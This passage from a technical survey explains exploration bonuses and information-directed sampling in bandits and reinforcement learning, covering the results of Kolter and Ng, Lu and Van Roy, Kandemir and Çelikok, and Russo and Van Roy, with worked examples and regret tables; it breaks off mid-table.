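Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, show how a bonus of this kind can fail to meet a standard called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm meets this standard if, with high probability, its policy is within ε of the best policy for the true environment on all but a number of steps that grows at most polynomially in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

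MBIE-EB meets this standard with a bonus of β/√n for a pair tried n times. Kolter and Ng prove that no algorithm can meet it if its bonus is at most β/nᵖ for a constant β and some p above ½. This rules out a bonus proportional to information gain, which shrinks as 1/n (p = 1).

The proof uses a bandit with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to estimate this probability. The other always gives a reward slightly below ¾, which the agent knows exactly. For β = 1 and p = 1, the proof sets this known reward at about 0.703. Suppose the agent has pulled the better arm 22 times and received a reward of 1 at most 14 times, which has a probability of 16%. The average reward is then at most 0.636, and adding the bonus of 1/22 gives at most 0.682. This is below 0.703, so the agent switches to the known arm. The better arm's estimate and bonus then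 stay fixed because the agent no longer pulls it, so the agent never switches back and loses an average of 0.047 per round forever.

With a bonus of 1/√22, the same 14 successes would give the better arm a score of 0.85, and the agent would keep pulling it. If we increase β to 10 in the bonus β/n, the proof needs about 2,100 pulls and a gap of only 0.005 between the arms, but the agent still has at least a 15% chance of getting stuck.

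### Two standards of optimality

Kolter and Ng nevertheless recommend a bonus that falls as 1/n. Their algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), keeps a Dirichlet belief about each row and plans as if the predicted probabilities were the true ones. It adds

β/(1 + n), with β = 2H²,

to each reward, where H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead and n includes the prior's counts. With probability at least 1 − δ, BEB is within ε of the optimal Bayesian policy at all but about

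(SAH⁶/ε²) ln(SA/δ)

steps, up to a constant factor, for S states and A actions. The PAC-MDP bounds that Kolter and Ng cite for comparison were of order S²AH⁶/ε³, ignoring logarithms.

The two theorems are compatible because they compare the agent with different policies. The PAC-MDP criterion uses the optimal policy for the true environment. The BEB theorem uses the policy that is optimal over the next H steps given the agent's own beliefs, and that policy also stops trying actions after unlucky outcomes.

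For example, suppose an agent has the belief Beta(50, 50) about the bias of a coin that pays 1 for heads, and a safe alternative pays 0.51. With three steps left, tossing the coin has no value for a Bayesian agent, because even two heads in a row would raise the expected payment to only 52/102 = 0.5098, and the agent would still prefer the safe option at the last step. The agent is right to ignore the coin, given its beliefs and horizon. But there is about a 16% chance that the coin's true bias exceeds 0.55, in which case an agent that keeps choosing the safe option loses more than 0.04 a round.

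The proof for BEB shows why 1/n is enough by the Bayesian standard. The absolute changes that one more observation makes to the predicted probabilities in a row sum to at most 2/(1 + n). Future learning can therefore improve the agent's plans only slightly, and Kolter and Ng show that a bonus of 2H²/(1 + n) covers everything the optimal Bayesian policy could gain from it. The bonus does not have to cover the error in the agent's estimates, which is usually much larger.

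Raw information gain with a large enough fixed weight would also be optimistic in this sense. Lu and Van Roy prove that I is at least 1/(6n) if the prior gives each of the m next states a count of at least 2/m. A bonus of 12H² times the information gain is then at least as large as BEB's. A curiosity reward can thus be a reasonable substitute for Bayesian planning but still fail to find the best policy.

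Kolter and Ng also compared the two kinds of bonus on a small chain of five states, in which each action has the opposite of its intended effect with probability 0.2. With the best β for each algorithm, BEB collected more reward than MBIE-EB because it stopped exploring sooner. The best β for BEB was 2.5, far below the 72 that the theorem requires for H = 6. Kolter and Ng call the two-armed example fairly extreme and note that the agent loses little in it even when it gets stuck.

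### From nats to reward

A bonus that has to cover errors against the truth needs a rule for converting information into reward. Pinsker's inequality provides one. It limits how much the average of a bounded quantity can differ between two probability distributions. If the quantity is the value v of the next state, and span(v) is the difference between its highest and lowest values, then

|Σₖ pₖvₖ − Σₖ p̄ₖvₖ| ≤ span(v) √(D(p ‖ p̄)/2).

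The left side is the error in the estimated value if p is the true row. Squaring both sides and averaging over the agent's posterior turns the left side into the posterior variance of the value. On the right, the average of D(p ‖ p̄) is the information gain. Therefore

posterior variance ≤ ½ span(v)² I,

and the standard deviation is at most span(v)√(I/2). For the coin, the span is 1, which is why its variance stayed below half the information gain. If heads led to a state worth 10 and tails to one worth nothing, 0.00498 nats would correspond to a standard deviation of at most 0.50.

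The derivation uses no property of the Dirichlet distribution, so an agent with any kind of belief about the row can use its information gain to bound the typical error, provided it knows the range of values.

### Regret bounds from square-root widths

Lu and Van Roy build their algorithms around widths of this form. For each action a, they look for a number Γ such that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/2, the mean reward of every action lies within

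(Γ/2) √I(θ; Y_a)

of the agent's estimate. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate plus width then has an expected regret for the round of at most

Γ √I(θ; Y_A) + δB,

where A is the action it takes and B is the range of possible rewards. This follows from the same optimism argument as in the previous section, and Thompson sampling satisfies the same kind of bound.

Adding up the rounds takes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the chain rule, and gives a Bayesian regret of at most

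Γ √(T · I(θ; all observations)) + δBT.

Setting δ = 1/T reduces the last term to B. The proof does not need the elliptical potential lemma to convert bonuses into information, because the widths are already a function of information. The bound also quantifies the benefit of prior knowledge. If an agent starts with a quarter as much to learn and Γ is the same, the leading term is half as large.

In a linear bandit with Gaussian beliefs and a finite number of actions, the formula for Γ is

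Γ = 4 √( s² ln(4|A|/δ) / ln(1 + s²/σ²) ),

where |A| is the number of actions, σ² is the noise variance and s is the posterior standard deviation of the action the agent is least sure of. For that action, the width comes to exactly √(2 ln(4|A|/δ)) standard deviations, which is what a Gaussian tail bound requires when it has to cover |A| actions. For the others it is wider than necessary. If s = σ, the excess is never more than 20%. If s = 10σ, the width of a familiar action can be 4.6 times what it needs to be, because √I grows much more slowly than the standard deviation when the agent is very unsure. The resulting regret is of order √(dT ln|A|) up to logarithms of T.

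For an MDP with a table of transition probabilities, Lu and Van Roy use the fact that a Dirichlet average has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with variance 1/n. If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated value of the next state is off by at most H√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. Since I is at least 1/(6n), and the count can at most double during an episode once it has reached H − 1, the width

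H √(24 ln(2/δ) · I)

is large enough. Over K episodes, this leads to a regret of order H^(3/2) √(K · I_total), up to logarithms. Lu and Van Roy prove that the total information I_total is at most of order S²A and conjecture that SA is the right order under suitable conditions, which would reduce the regret bound by a factor of √S. In their simulations, the prior gave each of N possible next states a count of 2/N. The total information from one row then appeared to grow only with the logarithm of N.

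All these widths rely on the prior being right. If θ is fixed and possibly the worst case, the multiplier has to grow as well. In the elliptical bonus, β grows with the information I_past that the agent has gained so far. Ignoring the bias term, and with R for the scale of the noise, the width for an action that offers a little more information I_next is close to

R √(2 ln(1/δ) + 2 I_past) · √(2 I_next).

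The multiplier depends on past information because noise can have misled the agent in each direction in which it has learned about θ. The same formula holds for functions described by a kernel. An agent that fixes its multiplier in advance has to replace I_past with its largest possible value, γ_T, which produces the factor of √γ_T in the standard guarantee for GP-UCB.

For smooth functions, both information and error fall more slowly than in a table, but the square-root relation still holds. For a Gaussian-process prior on a function with smoothness α in d dimensions, Caron and colleagues give n^(−1/(2 + d/α)) as the rate at which an information-gain bonus shrinks. This rate is slower than the 1/√n of a count bonus and is the usual rate for the error of the estimated function. The growth of γ_T for a Matérn kernel of the same smoothness implies that the average information per observation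 shrinks at least as fast as the square of this rate. With α = 5/2 and d = 3, the error falls as n^(−0.31) and the information as n^(−0.63).

### Exponents above and below one half

In active inference, an agent prefers plans with low expected free energy. Minimizing this score means maximizing the expected reward times a constant called the precision, plus the expected information gain. Dividing by the precision gives the expected reward plus the information gain divided by the precision, so the precision sets the exchange rate between nats and reward. The theory does not specify the precision's value.

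Kandemir and Çelikok examine which exchange rates lead to low regret. They separate information about the hidden state of the environment from information about the transition probabilities, which they call novelty and which is the I in the Dirichlet formula. If the agent observes the state exactly, the information about the hidden state equals the entropy of the agent's prediction of the next state, which includes noise. Even an agent that knows the true transitions and rewards can then prefer a worse option because its outcome is more random. With a precision of 1, three equally likely outcomes are enough to outweigh a reward difference of 1, since ln 3 is 1.10.

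Standard active-inference agents also choose their actions partly at random. With a fixed precision, every action keeps a minimum probability for ever, and this alone makes regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes K. To isolate the effect of the bonus, Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that always take the action with the highest score and add a bonus of

λ I^q

to each action's value. The exponent q is 1 for raw information gain and ½ for its square root.

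If q is above ½ and λ does not grow with K, there is an MDP in which the agent's expected regret grows in proportion to K. The MDP has four states, and each episode consists of a choice followed by a reward. The risky action leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The safe action leads to a state with reward ½ − Δ. The risky action is better by Δ on average, but the proof uses a Δ small enough that bad luck can make the risky action look worse.

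Take q = 1 and λ = 1, with a prior equivalent to one imaginary visit with reward 1. The proof then uses 800 risky episodes and Δ = 1/320, so the safe action is worth 0.4969. Suppose the average reward over those risky episodes is at most 0.4875. By the proof's bound, the bonuses and the prior together add at most 0.0063, so the risky action's score is at most 0.4938. The safe action's score never falls below 0.4969, because no bonus is negative. The agent therefore never takes the risky action again, which Kandemir and Çelikok call lock-out. They prove that such bad luck has a probability of at least 1/24 in general, and for 800 fair outcomes the probability is about 1/4.

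The result extends Kolter and Ng's theorem from PAC-MDP guarantees to regret. It also shows that, to keep regret at order √K, the weight λ must grow at least as fast as K^(q−½), unless the prior is very optimistic. For raw information gain, that rate is √K.

*VIME* and other curiosity methods for neural networks have no regret guarantees. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the theorem applies to the tabular counterparts of those that use information or posterior variance. The same proof rules out a bonus proportional to the posterior variance of the value, because variance also falls as 1/n. The problem is therefore how fast the bonus shrinks, not the use of information theory.

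If q is below ½, the agent explores too much. In the example, two actions lead to the same state but differ slightly in immediate reward. The bonus fades so slowly that the agent keeps returning to whichever action it has tried less, and it takes the worse one in at least a sixteenth of all episodes. With a small fixed λ, regret grows at least as fast as K^(1−q), which is K^(3/4) for q = ¼.

With an exponent of exactly ½, a constant weight almost works. The agent can still permanently stop choosing the risky option if its first 64 risky episodes all give no reward, which has probability 2⁻⁶⁴. A weight that grows as the square root of a logarithm makes the chance of stopping this way negligible.

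*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves a regret bound for active inference in bandits with a Gaussian-process prior by letting the weight β_t on the information gain I vary between rounds. In round t, the agent picks the action that maximises β_t I minus its expected cost. The proof assumes that β_t is always large enough for at least one action to have β_t I no smaller than its expected cost. The chosen action then also satisfies this, so the regret in that round is at most β_t I. Total regret is therefore at most the largest weight times the total information gain.

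This bound relates regret to information linearly, without a square root, but the growing weight has the same effect. In a linear problem, total information grows only with the logarithm of T, while no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below order √T. For the bound to hold in the worst case, the weight must therefore grow almost as fast as √T.

### The calibrated width

Kandemir and Çelikok repair the active-inference agent with Pinsker's inequality. Their calibrated version drops the information about the state, takes the highest-scoring action and uses the width

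2 span(V) √(ℓ I),

plus a smaller term of order Hℓ/n. Here V is the agent's optimistic value for the next state, and ℓ is a logarithmic factor that sets the confidence level. Written as a weight on raw information, the width is 2 span(V)√(ℓ/I) times I. That weight grows as √n, so the exchange rate between nats and reward changes as the agent learns. No constant precision can do this.

The calibrated agent's regret over T steps is of order

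H^(3/2) √(m S A T)

up to logarithms and terms that matter only in short runs, where m is now the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. Unlike Lu and Van Roy's bound, this one holds with high probability in every MDP of the given size, without averaging over a prior. In the paper, the agent may also treat groups of similar states as one, and S then counts the groups. Groups that mix states with different rewards or transitions add a further loss in every episode.

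Square-root calibration makes information gain safe to use, but not better than the alternatives. Bayes-UCBVI, an earlier algorithm that uses the same posterior, takes a high quantile of the next state's value under that posterior. Its bound in this setting has no factor of √m, and neither does the bound for UCBVI, which needs only visit counts.

The extra factor arises because information gain measures uncertainty about the whole row, and most of what the agent could learn about the row would not help it estimate the average of v. When the counts are large, I is close to (m − 1)/(2n), so span(v)√(I/2) is close to span(v)√((m − 1)/(4n)). The standard deviation of the value is never more than about span(v)/(2√n), however many next states there are. With 101 possible next states, the width based on information is at least ten times as large as the standard deviation.

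An agent can also learn things that have no bearing on reward. In another of their examples, the agent already knows the transitions between groups of states, but not which individual states it will see within each group. Because it can gain information about these states, it prefers a worse action that produces many different observations, and its regret grows in proportion to K if there are at least 2K + 2 states.

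### Goals chosen from the agent's data

Uncertainty about the whole row becomes useful when the reward function changes between episodes. Kandemir and Çelikok call each episode's reward function a goal and let an adversary choose it after seeing everything the agent has observed.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and an agent with a uniform Dirichlet prior has tried it 1,000 times. For a goal fixed in advance that gives a reward of 1 in half of the states, the agent's estimate has a typical error of about 0.015. If the goal is instead chosen after seeing the data, to reward exactly those states that came up less often than expected, the agent underestimates the action by about 0.11, more than seven times the typical error for the fixed goal. A width designed for one value function at a time does not cover such an error. Pinsker's inequality holds for every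 value function at once, and here √(I/2) is about 0.15.

For goals of this kind, Bayes-UCBVI can permanently rule out the best action, giving regret of at least order K/ln K. The calibrated agent with a uniform prior stays optimistic for every goal, and its regret grows only as √K.

This protection comes with higher regret. In the family of MDPs that Kandemir and Çelikok use for their lower bounds, regret is about √(SK) when the goal is fixed in advance. If the adversary chooses the starting states as well as the goals, and knows the transition probabilities, every agent has regret of order at least S^(3/4)√K, up to logarithms. The adversary's choice of goals reveals something about those probabilities, and an agent that does not use this evidence has regret of order at least S√K, which the calibrated agent attains. With 10,000 states, these two bounds exceed the fixed-goal regret by factors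 of 10 and 100.

The advantage is over widths tailored to one value function. An older confidence set, which bounds the sum of a row's absolute errors with a radius of about √(m/n), also covers every goal and needs only visit counts. The comparison with Bayes-UCBVI changes the prior as well as the width, and Kandemir and Çelikok leave open whether the calibrated agent would stay optimistic with Bayes-UCBVI's prior. Their results matter most for agents that set their own goals from experience, since such goals can align with the agent's errors even without an adversary.

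### Mixing uncertainty with reward

EUBRL, the algorithm of Ma and Lee, also takes the square root, but it does not simply add the result to the reward. Its measure of uncertainty for a state and action is

E = η(√x + √y),

where x is the uncertainty about the transition and y the uncertainty about the reward. Each can be a mutual information or a variance. The agent then plans with the reward

(1 − P) r + P E, where P = E/E_max,

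r is the estimated reward and E_max is the largest uncertainty, usually set by the prior. When the agent knows little, P is close to 1 and the unreliable estimate r hardly counts. As P falls, the estimate takes over.

Since P is proportional to E, P E is proportional to E² and falls as 1/n if η is fixed. A bonus that falls this fast can lock agents out, and the guarantees avoid this through the choice of η. In the proof of the bound on the number of poor steps, η includes the square root of a threshold at which one of the error terms becomes small enough, so η depends on the analysis and is not a universal constant. This is consistent with the rule that a bonus of order 1/n needs a growing weight.

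Ma and Lee prove that, with a suitable η, both the regret and the number of steps at which the agent is more than ε from optimal are within logarithmic factors of the best possible when T is large or ε is small. The Bayesian version covers a class of priors for which the square root of the uncertainty falls as 1/√n. This class includes a Dirichlet prior on transitions combined with a Gaussian prior on mean rewards.

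The proof can fail with a Normal-Gamma prior, which also treats the noise variance of the reward as unknown and bases its uncertainty on the spread of the observed rewards. If the rewards happen to be identical, the spread is zero and the uncertainty can vanish too quickly for the proof to work. Ma and Lee also construct a two-armed bandit in which η is 1 and the agent starts with a prior that is wrong but has little uncertainty. With positive probability, the agent stays with the worse arm indefinitely.

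In experiments, the differences between bonuses were small on easy problems. Ma and Lee report the average total reward over 1,000 steps on the five-state chain, and on a deterministic problem called Loop, in which the agent has to find the more rewarding of two loops:

| Algorithm | Bonus | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-MDP | None | 3,078 | 233 |
| BEB | Falls as 1/n | 3,430 | 386 |
| MBIE-EB | Falls as 1/√n | 3,462 | not reported |
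| EUBRL | Mixed with the reward | 3,473 | 395 |

Having some bonus matters far more here than how fast the bonus shrinks. MBIE-EB slightly outperforms BEB on the chain, but Kolter and Ng found the opposite over longer runs, so neither result is strong evidence about the rates. EUBRL's lead over MBIE-EB is smaller than its standard error of 16.

The choice of uncertainty measure made more difference on LazyChain, a longer chain that Ma and Lee designed. The agent starts in the middle and receives a penalty for every move, which it can avoid by doing nothing. The larger of the two rewards is at one end. With mutual information, EUBRL explored more than with variance and took slightly more steps to solve the task, but had the highest overall success rate.

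## Information-directed sampling: weighing regret against information

An agent that adds information to reward must choose how much weight to give information, and a fixed weight can leave it stuck on a suboptimal action. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) introduces information-directed sampling (IDS), an algorithm that uses a ratio instead of a sum. The ratio compares the reward an action is expected to lose with the information it is expected to provide. IDS counts only information about which action is best.

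### The information ratio

Let A* be the action with the highest expected reward under the true θ. The agent does not know A*, but its posterior over θ gives each action a probability of being A*. From the same posterior, the agent computes two numbers for each action a. One is the expected regret,

Δ(a) = E[r(A*) − r(a)],

where r(a) is the reward from a. The other is the information about the best action,

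g(a) = I(A*; Y_a),

which is the expected drop in the entropy of A* after observing the outcome Y_a. If the agent draws its action from a probability distribution π, its expected regret Δ(π) and expected information g(π) are averages over π. IDS chooses the π that minimises the information ratio,

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π),

then draws an action from π, observes the outcome and updates the posterior.

When g(π) is zero, the ratio is usually defined as zero if the expected regret is also zero and infinite otherwise, as *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) states. An agent that still expects some regret therefore never restricts itself to actions that reveal nothing.

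### An arm that reveals the winner

Suppose that one of eight arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other seven always give 0. Each of the eight is equally likely to be the rewarding arm. A ninth arm always gives 0, but pulling it reveals which of the eight gives 1.

The agent's uncertainty about the best arm is ln 8 = 2.08 nats. A guess identifies the best arm with probability 1/8 and otherwise leaves seven candidates, so its expected information gain is ln 8 − (7/8) ln 7 = 0.377 nats.

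| Action | Expected regret | Information (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess one of the eight arms | 0.875 | 0.377 | 2.03 |
| Take the revealing arm | 1 | 2.08 | 0.48 |

No mixture of the two has a lower ratio than the revealing arm alone, so IDS plays that arm first and the winner from then on, for a total regret of 1.

An optimistic agent never takes the ninth arm, because that arm is known to pay 0 and every remaining candidate has a higher upper confidence limit. Thompson sampling never takes it either, because it chooses only actions that might be best. Both make an average of 3.5 wrong guesses with eight candidates and (K − 1)/2 with K candidates, while the regret of IDS never exceeds 1.

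IDS guesses when there are two or three candidates and takes the revealing arm when there are four or more, because those choices have the lower ratio. This is the best possible policy, since guessing incurs an average regret of 0.5 with two candidates, 1 with three and 1.5 with four. IDS finds this policy without planning beyond the current round.

In Russo and Van Roy's version of the example, the revealing arm gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning arm, so the reward identifies the winning arm.

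Sometimes the agent can gain more information without any extra regret. In another of their examples, one of d coordinates of θ is 1 and the rest are 0. The agent can test any group of coordinates at once, and its reward is 1 divided by the size of the group if the group contains the right coordinate. Every group of untested coordinates has the same expected reward, because larger groups are more likely to contain the right one but give a smaller reward when they do. IDS tests half of the remaining coordinates each time, and with d = 1,024 it finds the right one in 10 rounds. Optimism and Thompson sampling test one coordinate at a time, because only a single coordinate can be the best action, and they need about 500 rounds on average. In the first round their information ratio is 129, compared with 1.44 for IDS.

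### Why a small ratio means small regret

By the chain rule, the expected information about A* over all T rounds cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty, H(A*). The definition of the ratio gives Δ_t = √(Ψ_t g_t) in round t, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the two factors:

E[R_T] = E Σₜ √Ψ_t √g_t

≤ √(E Σₜ Ψ_t) · √(E Σₜ g_t)

≤ √(Ψ̄ · H(A*) · T),

where Ψ̄ is the average expected information ratio over the T rounds. This proof explains why the ratio squares the regret. The bound holds for any policy, and IDS makes the current round's contribution to Ψ̄ as small as possible.

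In the example with the revealing arm, the ratio is 0.481 in the first round and zero afterwards. The bound is therefore √(0.481 × 2.079) = 1 for any number of rounds, which equals the regret of IDS.

A good prior lowers this bound too. If the agent starts out 90% sure of one of the eight candidates and considers the others equally likely, H(A*) falls from 2.08 to 0.52 nats, and the bound halves for the same average ratio.

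The same argument works for other measures of time and other exponents. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) proves a version for discounted rewards, in which 1/(1 − discount factor) takes the place of T. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) uses a ratio with the cube of the regret, for linear bandits in which only s of the features affect the reward. It bounds a version of this ratio by 27s/C, where C measures how well the available actions can explore every feature. If Δ³/g is at most Ψ₃, the counterpart of the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a regret of at most

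(Ψ₃ × total information)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

T^(2/3) grows faster than √T, but the bound on the ratio does not grow with the total number of features, so it is useful when there are many features and few rounds.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his method in 1933. Because the agent acts on a random draw of θ from its posterior, it chooses each action with the probability that the action is A*. Researchers largely ignored the method until experiments in 2010 and 2011 showed how well it worked. Companies including Microsoft and LinkedIn then adopted it.

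Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, introduced the information ratio to explain this performance. Suppose there are K actions, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards is at most 1, and α_a is the posterior probability that action a is best. Because Thompson sampling chooses a with the same probability α_a, its expected regret is

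Δ = Σ_a α_a (E[r(a) | A* = a] − E[r(a)]).

Each term in brackets is the amount by which the agent would raise its estimate of an action's reward on learning that this action is the best. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Δ² ≤ K Σ_a α_a² (E[r(a) | A* = a] − E[r(a)])².

The right side only grows if the sum also includes how much the estimate for a would change on learning that some other action a* is best, with weight α_a α_a*. By Pinsker's inequality, each squared change is at most half the KL divergence between the agent's prediction for a with and without knowing that A* = a*. The weighted sum of those divergences is the information g, so

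Δ² ≤ (K/2) g.

The information ratio is therefore at most K/2. Thompson sampling can have high expected regret only when its outcome is likely to be informative. When observing one action also provides information about others, the ratio is smaller:

| Problem | Bound on the ratio | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| K actions, no further assumptions | K/2 | √(K H(A*) T / 2) |
| Linear bandit with d features | d/2 | √(d H(A*) T / 2) |
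| Choose m of d independent items, see the reward of each, earn their average | d/(2m²) | √(d H(A*) T / 2) / m |
| The agent sees the same outcome whichever action it takes | 1/2 | √(H(A*) T / 2) |

The proof for linear bandits arranges the changes in estimated reward in a K-by-K table. Each entry is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, so the table has rank at most d, which allows d to replace K in the Cauchy–Schwarz step.

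For any posterior, the ratio of IDS is at most that of Thompson sampling, so these bounds also apply to IDS. This does not prove that IDS always has lower regret, because the two agents take different actions and soon have different posteriors.

### Why IDS randomises

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, which the agent knows. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾ or ¼, and the agent assigns probability p to ¾. A rule that always picks the same arm for the same p can have regret that grows in proportion to T. If the rule picks the known arm at some p, an agent with that belief learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it picks the known arm forever. If the rule picks the unknown arm at every p, the agent keeps picking it even if it is the worse arm.

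IDS instead takes the unknown arm with a probability that depends on p. The expected regret is p/4 for the known arm and (1 − p)/4 for the unknown one, and only the unknown arm is informative. Minimising the ratio gives the unknown arm a probability of

p / (1 − 2p)

when p is below 1/3, and 1 otherwise. At p = 0.2, IDS takes the unknown arm a third of the time and Thompson sampling a fifth of the time. As p approaches zero, both probabilities do as well.

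The knowledge gradient, which values an observation by how much it would improve the agent's next choice, fails on the same problem. If p is ¼ or less, a single success cannot make the unknown arm look better than the known one, so the knowledge gradient assigns the observation no value and the agent never tries the arm. IDS values the change in belief even when it takes several such changes to affect a decision.

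IDS never needs to mix more than two actions, however many are available. The agent can therefore find the best distribution by checking every pair of actions and solving for a single probability for each pair. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) uses the same search when the best action depends on a context that the agent observes before choosing.

### Information about everything or about the best action

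Curiosity rewards and the linear-Gaussian formula measure information about all the model parameters, I(θ; Y). IDS measures only information about the optimal action, I(A*; Y), which is never larger than I(θ; Y) because θ determines A*.

Russo and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a shop that recommends products to a customer. The customer ranks n products in an order unknown to the shop and picks their favourite from whatever the shop offers. The shop receives a reward of 1 if that product is the customer's first choice overall, ½ if it is their second, ⅓ if it is their third, and so on. The shop's best action is to offer everything, and it can know this without any information about the customer's ranking.

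Suppose the shop has offered all ten of its products once and seen the customer's favourite. Offering everything again earns a reward of 1 and reveals nothing new. Leaving out the favourite earns ½ but reveals the second choice, which provides ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats of information about θ. An agent that adds these nats to the reward, at one unit of reward per nat, would leave out the favourite, whereas IDS would keep it in because A* is already certain.

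The regret bound also holds if the ratio uses information about θ instead of A* and H(θ) replaces H(A*). This change can only increase the denominator, so the ratio cannot rise, but H(θ) can be far larger than H(A*). For example, the order of ten products has an entropy of ln 10!, or 15.1 nats, while H(A*) is zero.

Information about θ is often much easier to compute than information about A*. Even in the linear-Gaussian case, I(A*; Y) has no simple formula, because it depends on the probability that each action is best and on what the agent would predict if it knew the best action.

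### Learning targets

An agent may not need to know exactly which action is best. With a million actions, H(A*) can be as high as 13.8 nats, although thousands of the actions may be almost as good as the best. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, Dong and Van Roy (2018) replace the entropy in the regret bound with the information needed to act almost optimally. This quantity comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information an approximate description requires. The resulting bound is near-optimal for linear bandits, whereas the entropy can grow without limit as the number of actions increases.

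For example, suppose 1,024 actions fall into eight groups of 128, and the rewards within a group differ by at most 0.01. Finding the best action takes up to 6.93 nats, and finding the best group takes up to 2.08. An agent that looks only for the best group may lose 0.01 a round for ever, but it has less to learn. If the information ratio is 4 in both cases, the bounds on regret are:

| Rounds | Looking for the best action | Looking for the best group |
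|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 527 | 388 |
| 1 million | 5,266 | 12,884 |

The coarser goal has the better bound for up to about 57,000 rounds.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al., 2021) makes the choice of what to learn an explicit part of an agent's design. The designer picks a learning target, which could be the best action, a good enough action or a simplified model of the environment. The agent then measures information gain about that target and can ignore everything else. This is essential in a complex environment, where an agent that tried to learn every detail would never finish.

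A designer may not know in advance which target is realistic. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy let the agent work out its own target. The designer sets a single number that weighs lost reward against the information the agent must acquire, and the agent uses rate-distortion theory to compute the best target for that trade-off.

### Computing the ratio

Even with independent arms, IDS needs numerical integration in every round to compute the probability that each arm is best and what knowing the best arm would imply for the others. With 70 win-or-lose arms, Russo and Van Roy's implementation took 0.19 seconds per decision, compared with 0.00003 seconds for Thompson sampling.

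A cheaper version replaces the information with a variance,

v(a) = Var(E[r(a) | A*]),

which measures how much the estimated reward of a depends on which action is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality shows that g(a) is at least 2v(a), so an action with a high v(a) must be informative. Variance-based IDS minimises Δ(π)²/v(π) and keeps the ratio bounds of K/2 and d/2.

In a linear bandit, this version closely resembles an uncertainty bonus. The variance is v(a) = φᵀLφ, where L is the covariance matrix of E[θ | A*], the agent's estimate of θ if it knew which action was best. The squared elliptical bonus is proportional to φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the full posterior covariance of θ. By the law of total variance, φᵀLφ is never larger than φᵀΣφ, because φᵀLφ leaves out the uncertainty about θ that would remain if the agent knew the best action. The agent can estimate L from random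 draws of θ by grouping them by which action is best.

Russo and Van Roy compared average regret over 2,000 simulated runs of three problems. Two had ten independent arms and lasted 1,000 rounds. The third was a shorter linear bandit with 30 actions and five features. In the last two columns, IDS is the variance-based version:

| Algorithm | Win-or-lose arms | Gaussian arms | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
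| IDS | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes-UCB (optimism with posterior quantiles) | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Optimism with a provably valid bonus | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| Optimism with a tuned bonus | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |

For the win-or-lose arms, the theoretical bound is 107, about six times the actual regret of IDS. In the other two problems, an uncertainty bonus with a well-chosen multiplier does at least as well as IDS. But Russo and Van Roy chose that multiplier by testing many values on the same kind of problem, while IDS needed no tuning.

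IDS also had some very bad runs. With Gaussian arms, its median regret was 39, compared with 62 for Thompson sampling, but its regret exceeded 158 in the worst 5% of runs, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling.

### Replacing the prior with a confidence ellipsoid

Kirschner and Krause adapt IDS to a fixed, unknown θ with no prior. The true regret of an action is then fixed but unknown, so the agent uses the largest value that its confidence limits allow, which is the highest upper limit of any action minus the lower limit of the action being evaluated. If the limits are valid, this estimate is never below the true regret.

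The information term comes from the same ellipsoid. Let φ* be the feature vector of the optimistic action, the one with the highest upper limit. The information from action a is

I(a) = ½ ln [ φ*ᵀV⁻¹φ* / φ*ᵀV_a⁻¹φ* ],

where V_a is the matrix V after one observation of a. It measures how much that observation would narrow the ellipsoid in the direction of φ*. Under Gaussian beliefs, it is the mutual information between the observation and the value of the optimistic action.

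The regret bound for this version generalises the one for optimism. The optimistic action has an estimated regret of twice its bonus, which is 2β√u with u = φ*ᵀV⁻¹φ*, and its information is ½ ln(1 + u). If u is at most 1, the ratio of squared regret to information is at most 16β². IDS chooses an action whose ratio is no larger than the optimistic action's, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a regret of at most 4β√(T I_T), the same form as the bound for optimism.

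In this setting, the agent can also take the single action with the lowest ratio instead of randomising. Suder and Laber (2025), in *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits*, note that this deterministic version keeps the regret bounds and did as well as or better than the randomised one in earlier simulations. When the optimistic action's upper limit is no higher than the value of a known arm, the known arm's estimated regret is zero and the agent can settle on it. A Bayesian agent never reaches this point in the example with one known arm, because its expected regret from that arm stays above zero.

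### Unequal noise

When some actions are noisier than others, Kirschner and Krause divide each φφᵀ in V by the noise variance ρ² of that action.

In the earlier example with two directions, V = diag(10, 1), β = 1, and the actions (1, 0), the diagonal and (0, 1) have estimated rewards of 0.45, 0.32 and 0. The diagonal is the optimistic action, with an upper limit of 1.06. The table gives the deterministic ratio when every action has noise of standard deviation 1, and again when the noise of (0, 1) is only 0.2:

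| Action | Estimated regret | Information, equal noise | Ratio, equal noise | Ratio, (0, 1) quieter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.93 | 0.004 | 207 | 207 |
| Diagonal | 1.48 | 0.219 | **10.0** | 10.0 |
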